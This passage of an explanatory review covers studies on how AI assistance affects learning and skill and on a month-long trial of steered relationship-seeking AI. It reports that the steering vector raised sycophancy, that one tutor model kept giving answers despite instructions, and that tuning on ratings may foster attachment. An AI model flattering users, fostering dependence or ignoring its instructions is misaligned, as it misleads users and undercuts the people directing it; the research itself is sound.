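Feedback also affected how much people liked the assistant. In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answers. They liked the consistently wrong assistant less than the accurate one and rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the accurate one. Ratings can therefore reflect the quality of advice when people learn the outcome within minutes. Someone who asks an AI about a career or a relationship may wait months to learn the outcome, and may never know how much the advice affected it.

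## Experiments on learning and skill

Researchers can look for skill loss by testing people without the AI soon after they have practised with it, rather than waiting months. Some of these experiments found that AI users did worse afterwards, some found no difference, and a large trial in universities found that students did better. The results seem to depend heavily on how the AI responded to requests for help.

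### Taking the AI away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people from an online recruitment platform. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

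The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so extra skipping accounts for 9 points of the 17-point gap in problems solved, and extra wrong answers for the other 8.

However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying. This rule and a check for inattention removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group, so weak solvers tended to remain only in the AI group. This could account for the entire result. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, including them would give both groups a solve rate of about 55% on those problems.

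The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first took a short pretest without help, and exclusions based on it removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019), a gap about a third as large as in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer significant (p = 0.239).

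In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. They answered five questions with or without the AI, then three without it. The AI group solved 76% of the final three questions, compared with 89% for the control group (p = 0.007). The AI group also skipped more of them, 8% compared with 1% (p = 0.008). Skips included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the text. The evidence that AI makes people give up comes mainly from this experiment, because the first had the exclusion problem and the second found no clear difference.

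Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised and much of the AI group had not. The experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they cannot show whether the loss lasts until the next day or builds up with regular use.

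### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | n/a | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the losses were concentrated among those who asked for answers. Because participants chose how to use the AI, this doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. The four groups had similar pretest scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but the pretest had only three easy problems and seems to have missed some differences between the groups. People who ignored the AI practised unaided, just like the control group, yet their solve rate on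 the final problems was 12 points higher (third row of the table). The AI can hardly have caused that, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

### Two tutors built on one model

A stronger test assigns the style of help at random. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports such an experiment, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards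 students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- The control group had only their textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a chat interface like ChatGPT. Its instructions told GPT-4 to act as a tutor and help the student solve the current problem.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same interface and the same model, but the instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to give hints and not the answer.

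| Practice | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base, compared with control | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor, compared with control | +36.1 | −0.4 |

Compared with students who practiced with a textbook, students who used GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, but the effect on their exam scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

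Besides being designed to give hints, GPT Tutor had the solutions, whereas GPT Base had to work them out and was right only 51% of the time. Students who used GPT Base might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned its mistakes. To test this, the researchers compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its errors greatly reduced practice scores but had a much smaller effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers estimated that practising with the chatbot on a problem it always got right would still lower students' exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the average loss. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers believe they did worse mainly because they used it as a "crutch". The estimate supports this view, although it is imprecise and not statistically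 significant by itself.

A model from 2026 would rarely get such problems wrong. This accuracy would remove the smaller part of the loss but could increase the larger part, because a student who always receives a correct answer has even less reason to work on the problem.

Students in both AI groups were too optimistic about their results. The GPT Base group learned less than the control group without realizing it, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly believed it had done better on the exam. Their impressions may still have ranked the two designs correctly. Preference tuning uses only differences between scores, so an overestimate shared by both designs would cancel out. GPT Tutor also led GPT Base on practice scores, although its access to the solutions must explain some of that lead. An immediate measure can therefore be a poor guide to whether students should use AI at all and still rank two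 AI designs correctly. However, no student tried both designs, so the study does not show which one students would have chosen.

The exam came right after practice, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the study did not test whether students who struggled with a textbook remembered more or less a month later than students who got hints.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning a skill they might need at work. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, which could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

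The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), a gap the researchers describe as two grade points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to find such errors. The AI group was not significantly faster on average (p = 0.391), although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

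Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have noticed the difference. The group without AI reported learning more, while both groups said they enjoyed the tasks. A developer would have seen a warning sign by asking people at the end of the session how much they had learned, but not by asking whether they had enjoyed it.

Some participants in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which helps explain why the group was no faster. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways that participants worked with the assistant.

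| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got code from the AI, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

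The people who took longest also scored lowest, so time spent on the task did not by itself protect learning. Four people took finished code and asked nothing more, and they scored 39% on the quiz. Two others took finished code and then asked questions until they understood it, and they scored 86%. If that difference held up in a larger study, it would mean that a full solution does little damage when the learner then works through it. But two people are far too few to establish this. As in the fractions experiment, people also chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been the ones who found Trio hardest.

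Online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may have control groups that include AI users. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning only reduced this to about 25%. For the main study, the researchers changed platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance.

### Endoscopists and polyp detection

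People who already have a skill might lose it through disuse, which is a different risk from never learning it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence of this loss among clinicians. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), was of endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. The AI analysed the camera's video during the examination and marked possible growths, so it was not a preference-tuned chatbot.

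Margaret Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) summarises and criticises a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of 28 years' experience. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (p = 0.009). The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

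The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Most of the inspection happens during withdrawal, and the time spent on it can strongly affect how much doctors find.

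A later and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. The researchers measured how often 13 Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The 5,013 examinations took place before the endoscopists had a detection system, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

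| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small lasting change.

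Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of vigilance might therefore appear while doctors are using the AI and fade once they stop. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the system, since it did not measurably help them. In that case, we can learn little from their results about doctors who do rely on one.

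AI might also help trainees build the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed past records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. With only six doctors, the difference could easily reflect individual talent.

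### Trials in which AI improved learning

The largest trial in this area, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026), found a benefit. It recruited 42 instructors with 7,200 students, mostly in applied technical subjects such as statistics and data analytics. Before each term, every instructor proposed a way to use AI in their course. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to introduce it immediately or wait at least one term.

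The instructors built coaching agents that asked students questions (19 classes), tutors for practice and exam preparation (18), and role-play with simulated people or organisations (eight). Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

The researchers measured learning with supervised exams that students took without AI. They calculated how much each class's scores differed from those of the same instructor's earlier classes, then compared this change between classes with the new tools and classes without them. Scores rose by an estimated 0.32 standard deviations in an analysis of individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in an analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). An average student who gained 0.32 standard deviations would overtake about an eighth of the class. For comparison, the paper cites a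 median gain of 0.10 in randomised trials with schoolchildren.

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true benefit could be small. The researchers also left ten class-terms out of the learning analysis because students could have used AI in the exams, which is a sensible reason, but they had not planned the exclusion in advance. An instructor who has just built a new tool may also teach the whole course with more energy, which would raise scores even if the tool had no effect.

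Students in the control classes could still use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial comes closer to comparing two kinds of AI help than to comparing AI with nothing. Li, Bray and colleagues contrast their results with earlier trials that found harm, and credit the difference to instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That explanation is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it because no class received a centrally designed tool. The trial was also too small to show which of the instructors' designs worked.

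Students' ratings of the courses did not rise with their exam scores. Course evaluations fell by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations or so, which was not significant, and measures of engagement such as attendance and completed homework did not change significantly either. The usual end-of-term evaluations would therefore have given a university no reason to keep the tools. However, when the researchers asked students directly about the AI, 16 times as many said it had improved the course as said it had made it worse. Only 41% of students in the classes with AI replied, and their answers measured satisfaction with the tool rather than with the course.

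Smaller studies have also found benefits. In a 2023 trial at Harvard, fewer than 200 undergraduates used an AI physics tutor. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* (2024) reports that they learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in their usual physics class, and in less time. This result and the Turkish one can both be true because the Harvard trial compared the tutor with a class, not with unaided practice.

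*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) is especially relevant to the choice between a hint and a full solution, because ChatGPT's help consisted of worked solutions. In this online experiment with 274 participants, those who received ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors were not significantly different. A full solution can therefore teach, at least when the alternative is no help.

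### What learners want and what they ask for

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, surveyed 90 students who had studied programming and 50 people who had taught it. Among the students, 68% preferred direct help, while 62% of the educators preferred indirect help such as hints. If both groups rated the same pair of replies, the students' ratings might well train a model to give direct help and the educators' ratings might train it to give hints.

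But the students agreed with the educators on other questions. Both groups put asking an AI to write code last when asked which requests were most valuable for learning. Both most often chose a step-by-step plan as the most help a course should allow, and both most often wanted instructors to set a maximum level of help and let students choose within it. These students seem to want help that gets them moving again, which is not necessarily the finished solution.

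In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 pupils at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors for mathematics. When they were stuck, 65.6% wanted hints, 17.5% wanted more time to think, 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they did not understand, and only 3.0% wanted the correct answer. More than half added, in their own words, that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

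The subject and the students' ages may explain some of the difference between the surveys, but the wording probably matters too. The Chinese pupils could choose "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking", which includes a good reason for choosing it. The only alternative was an answer without an explanation. Teachers had also sent pupils the invitation to take part, so pupils may have given the answer a teacher would like, even though the survey was anonymous.

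Participants in two of the studies tended to use the AI for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, more than twice as many people said they had used it mainly for answers as for hints, and the Turkish students' most common message was a request for the answer. Neither group had much immediate reason to do otherwise. The online participants received a fixed fee and may not have cared about fractions, while the students' practice scores counted towards their grades. In Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, 21 of the 25 programmers asked for at least one explanation, 16 asked for code, and only four asked for nothing but code, even though they had been told to work fast.

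Students can also appreciate a tutor that withholds answers. Gold and Geng gave 127 students in a data science course at Boston University a GPT-4-based homework assistant that replied with guiding questions. The students generally found it helpful for learning, though they were judging one design rather than choosing between two. In Ma and colleagues' survey, however, both students and educators rated guiding questions among the least helpful forms of indirect help.

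Stated preferences, requests and test results therefore come from different people in different settings. The Chinese pupils said they wanted hints, but nobody recorded what they typed when stuck. The Turkish students' requests and exam results were both recorded, but those who asked for answers might have chosen the hint if they had seen both replies side by side. None of these studies collected that side-by-side choice, which a preference dataset would contain.

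### From learning trials to preference tuning

A trial of AI against no AI tests the third step of the claim only loosely, because preference tuning changes which replies a model gives, not whether people use AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the assistant had the solutions and supplied them on request. A printed answer key, which owes nothing to raters' preferences, might have had much the same effect. Preference tuning may have made GPT-5 more likely to give a bare answer instead of a first step, but the experiments did not compare it with a differently tuned model. The Polish doctors used a system that wrote no replies, so if it did reduce their skill, the loss did not depend on preference-tuned replies.

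Bastani and colleagues' comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is more informative, because both designs offered help but only GPT Base harmed exam results. Both used the same model, so preference tuning cannot explain the difference. But the result shows that the style of replies can affect learning, so it could also matter whether raters reward finished solutions or guided hints.

Rewarding a model for withholding answers would be too simple. GPT Tutor's hints drew on the correct solution and teachers' notes, and a model without these might give worse hints. ChatGPT's worked solutions helped people learn, and finished code may have helped the two programmers who then asked about it. A better target for learners might be a reply that gets them to do some of the reasoning, whether it starts with a hint or a full solution. A rater would find it harder to judge from the text whether a reply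 does this, because it depends on what the learner does next.

Instructions can change a model's style without retraining, as they did for GPT Tutor, but models do not always follow them. One instructor in the 19-university trial changed a prompt several times and found that the AI still "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". A single anecdote cannot show which part of the model's training produced this behavior.

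## A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI

Attachment to an AI develops over many conversations, so a single-session experiment cannot track its growth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed about 2,000 people for four weeks. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied how hard an AI tried to befriend its users. They collected ratings after every conversation and also measured attachment and wellbeing. The trial therefore provides evidence on the first and third steps of the claim, but only for this one trait.

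Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a social bond. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, discloses more about itself over time and acts as if it has a personal stake in the user. A relationship-avoiding assistant is formal and impersonal.

### Setting the strength of the trait

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Like other language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which each layer of the model transforms and passes on. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction:

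steered activation = original activation + λ · v

Here v is the vector and λ is its strength. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Positive values make the model more relationship-seeking, negative values make it more relationship-avoiding, and zero leaves it unchanged.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then trained only v, using a variant of DPO that compares the model with and without the vector. Training randomly adds or subtracts v. The relationship-seeking reply counts as the chosen one when v is added, and the relationship-avoiding reply does when v is subtracted, which trains the same vector to work in both directions.

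Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a less social style, models following instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used strengths of ±1.5, beyond the range of the trial. The unsteered model was as easy to shift as the instructed ones. Partly for this reason, the main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones and leave out the unsteered model. These results show the effect of a friendly AI relative to a deliberately cold one, and the difference from an ordinary assistant could be smaller.

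Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is effective on average, but that its effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. For this trial, however, a preliminary study with 297 people found that the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with hardly any loss of coherence.

The vector also increased sycophancy, with average test scores rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training for warmth increases sycophancy. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from agreement and flattery rather than from claimed feelings or self-disclosure.

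### Twenty conversations or one

The main trial had 2,026 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population. They talked with their assigned AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy debates, and to use a model either with or without access to their earlier conversations. The five strengths, two kinds of topic and two memory settings made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each.

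A second study gave 1,506 people a single conversation and surveyed them again a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the version of the AI in both studies, but did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, so they are similar but may still differ in other ways.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes, though 84% of people whose model had memory noticed that it was personalised. One possible reason for the small difference is that relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even without memory.

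### Ratings after each conversation

Participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. After the first conversation, people given a relationship-seeking version rated it 11 points more engaging than others rated a relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding AI.

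Ratings were highest for moderate relationship-seeking, at λ = +0.5, and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become sceptical or uncomfortable when a machine is too openly social. Preference tuning on ratings like these would therefore make a cold model friendlier, but only up to a point.

Averaged over the month, relationship-seeking versions scored 7.4 points higher for likeability and 5.4 points higher for engagement, but only 0.2 points higher for helpfulness, with a margin of error of about two points. If participants' judgments carried over to side-by-side choices, a developer who asked raters which reply they liked better would strengthen relationship-seeking, while asking which was more helpful would have little effect on it. Many comparison tasks ask for an overall preference, which could mix likeability and helpfulness.

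People also differ in how social they want an AI to be, which an average rating doesn't show. In an earlier collection of preferences that users described in their own words, users differed most on a scale from traits such as "cheeky" and "affectionate" to traits such as "technical" and "analytical".

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but they can separate. Some theories of addiction hold that an addicted person may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. This trial measured changes in what people enjoy, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the crisp-eating guest left out.

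The researchers measured liking by the ratings of likeability and engagement. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, the sadness participants reported each week about the conversations ending. They also asked whether participants felt understood by the AI, relied on it and were comfortable telling it personal information. At the start and end of the study, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the future.

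The table shows average differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. The third column compares people assigned to emotional topics with people assigned to political ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
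| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Desire for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.37 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

Relationship-seeking increased every measure of attachment in the table, but the topic of conversation had about three times as large an effect on reliance. People who discuss their personal lives with an assistant could therefore come to rely on it even if its developer made it less social.

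Separation distress and desire for future companionship also peaked at moderate strength, at about the same point as the ratings. An AI that people find a little too friendly therefore poses less risk of attachment than one they like. This is a problem for preference tuning, because the version people rate highest is also the one they are most distressed to lose.

Over the four weeks, separation distress rose in all groups, by an average of 1.92 points per week, and it rose faster with relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it may reflect sadness at a real ending rather than an attachment that had been growing steadily since the first week. Participants in all groups also came to feel less understood, and this decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues point out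 that novelty also fades in healthy human relationships, but that understanding usually deepens.

The desire for future companionship is closer to the ordinary meaning of wanting, and repeated conversations seem to affect it. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on this desire a month later (p = 0.476). *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), an earlier paper by Kirk and others, argued that users' preferences evolve through contact with an AI. The trial supports this, although participants only reported an intention and nobody checked whether they acted on it.

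To get a measure that did not depend on self-reports, the researchers also told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the AI. Participants received no extra pay for the time this took. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation study. However, relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones (p = 0.389), because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues think that some of them were curious about how it would respond. With that version, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% with any other.

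### People who wanted the AI more and liked it less

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in each for every participant.

| Liking over the month | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers say the 23.4% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed signals of dependency formation. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones (odds ratio 1.32, one-sided p = 0.012), with one additional case for every 20 people. Those two figures imply rates of roughly 26% and 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking AI would presumably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too. The difference was larger between emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking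 AI and political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, at one additional case for every 12 people.

The label "dependency" overstates the evidence. The grouping depends only on the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in wanting are enough. Liking fell for 42.5% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. Both happened for 23.4%, fewer than the 29% expected if the two trends were unrelated, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

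Fading novelty could also explain some of the extra cases, because ratings of the friendly versions started higher and had more room to drop. Someone whose rating of a friendly AI falls from 80 to 75 counts as liking it less, and someone whose rating of a cold AI rises from 55 to 60 counts as liking it more, even though the first person still likes their AI better.

### Mood and wellbeing

People felt 2.89 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The trial also used standard questionnaires to score emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and social connection). After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) or social health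 (+0.05, −0.04 to 0.13). These narrow intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely, at least for this amount of use and compared with a relationship-avoiding AI.

The topic did have a small effect. People assigned to emotional conversations ended with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people assigned to political ones (p = 0.037), a gap that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The emotional conversations may not have done any harm, because people who had them for a month ended with about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed politics for a month ended 0.16 standard deviations higher than the single-conversation group. Kirk and colleagues call the missed improvement an opportunity cost. The comparison with the single-conversation study was not randomised, so it is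 unclear whether a month of political conversation with an AI improves people's emotional health.

The trial could not test whether an AI that people want more harms them by taking time away from friends, sleep or exercise, which Kirk and colleagues consider a more likely danger than the conversations themselves. Every participant was asked to have the same number of short conversations, whichever version of the AI they had, so a more attractive version had little opportunity to take up more of their day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI about a year apart, links sustained companionship use to less human interaction and lower wellbeing. Those users chose how much to use the service, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the AI from whatever led them to use it.

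### Whether attachment is a harm

Under the definition used so far, distress at being without an AI counts as dependence only if the benefits of using the AI do not explain it. The lack of any lasting gain in wellbeing makes dependence more plausible, but enjoyment is also a benefit, and people can miss a pleasant daily conversation without being dependent on it.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies do not show that people's bonds with these systems amount to true attachment or to a distinct behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feel distressed when separated from it. Problematic use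 means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress directly and touched on some other features of attachment. They did not test for loss of control, and participants had no occasion to show it because the researchers set the schedule.

Sadness about losing an AI can also take very different forms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, imagined losing it. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though not to be noticeably more disappointed, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet. These users had chosen a companion chatbot. A six-point difference on a sadness scale among paid volunteers may reflect a much milder feeling.

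People who already used AI heavily scored 11.4 points higher for separation distress than people who rarely or never used it, and lonelier people wanted more AI companionship in future although they found the AI less engaging. But in 104 tests, the researchers found no group that was reliably more sensitive to the combination of relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversation. Heavy users seem to become more attached to whatever AI they are given, or to have had that tendency before the trial. The trial was not designed to detect rare and severe reactions.

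A month with a relationship-seeking AI also made participants 11 points more likely to say that AI seems conscious and 5 points more likely to say that it really is conscious, although most remained sceptical.

### From steering to preference tuning

Kirk and colleagues conclude that AI developers collect preferences when relationship-seeking is most appealing, and so overestimate how much people will like it later. The trial supports this, but people still found the relationship-seeking versions 4 points more engaging in the twentieth session. Ratings collected a month later would therefore have favoured the same versions by a smaller margin, which would weaken the pressure towards friendliness but not reverse it.

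Across the versions in the trial, higher ratings went with more separation distress and more desire for future AI companionship, but had almost no relation to emotional or social health. If those relationships also hold among a model's candidate replies in training, the covariance rule implies that tuning on engagement would increase attachment and leave wellbeing about the same. That would be a real effect on a later outcome, but it falls well short of showing that preference tuning makes people unhappy.

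Even this depends on the second step, which the trial did not test. The steering vector came from an algorithm that learns from preferences, but the researchers labelled the relationship-seeking replies as chosen because those were the replies they wanted, not because anyone had preferred them. No one in the trial compared two replies side by side. The experiment therefore shows how strengthening the trait affects people, regardless of what strengthens it.

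To test whether models are becoming more relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release date (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median 2025 model behaved like the trial's model at λ = 0.27, about halfway between the unsteered version and the version that produced the most attachment.

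Preference tuning is one possible cause of this trend. Developers also write personalities for their assistants, choose friendly example conversations for them to imitate, and sell warmth as a feature. OpenAI now lets users pick between warm and robotic tones. All of these practices changed during the same three years. The researchers also built their test set to bring out the trait, so the scores may not reflect how social the models are in everyday use. To attribute the trend to ratings, researchers would need to compare versions of one model from before and after preference tuning, as in the studies of sycophancy by Yang and colleagues and by Blank and colleagues.

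Some later descriptions of the trial go beyond its results. A summary of a talk by AISI's Anna Gausen, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), refers to "addiction-like patterns", and in the talk Gausen said that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment and separation distress. The evidence for a loop is that people who were sadder about losing the AI also wanted more AI companionship in future. That correlation would also appear if some people were drawn to AI companionship for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues say only that repeated use "may create self-reinforcing cycles of demand". They also note that, unlike in known addictions, the highest dose produced less attachment than a moderate one, and they found no explicit harm.

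The trial also had no group that went without AI. A three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included one, alongside groups that used sycophantic, neutral or challenging versions of an AI. Because that trial varied sycophancy, a related trait, its results could support or weaken the general pattern but would not replicate the result for relationship-seeking.

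## Other trials lasting weeks

Unlike Kirk and colleagues' trial, several others had a comparison group that used less AI or none. The effects were mostly small or undetectable, and some were beneficial.

### Voice, text and topic in ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The 981 people who finished it had agreed to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned two features of that use:

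- The mode was text, a voice with a neutral and professional personality, or a voice with a more engaging personality.
- The conversation was personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) or up to the participant.

This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each. Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they could not see any change during that week. People could use the chatbot for as long as they liked beyond the required minimum. Most did little more than that, but a few used it far more.

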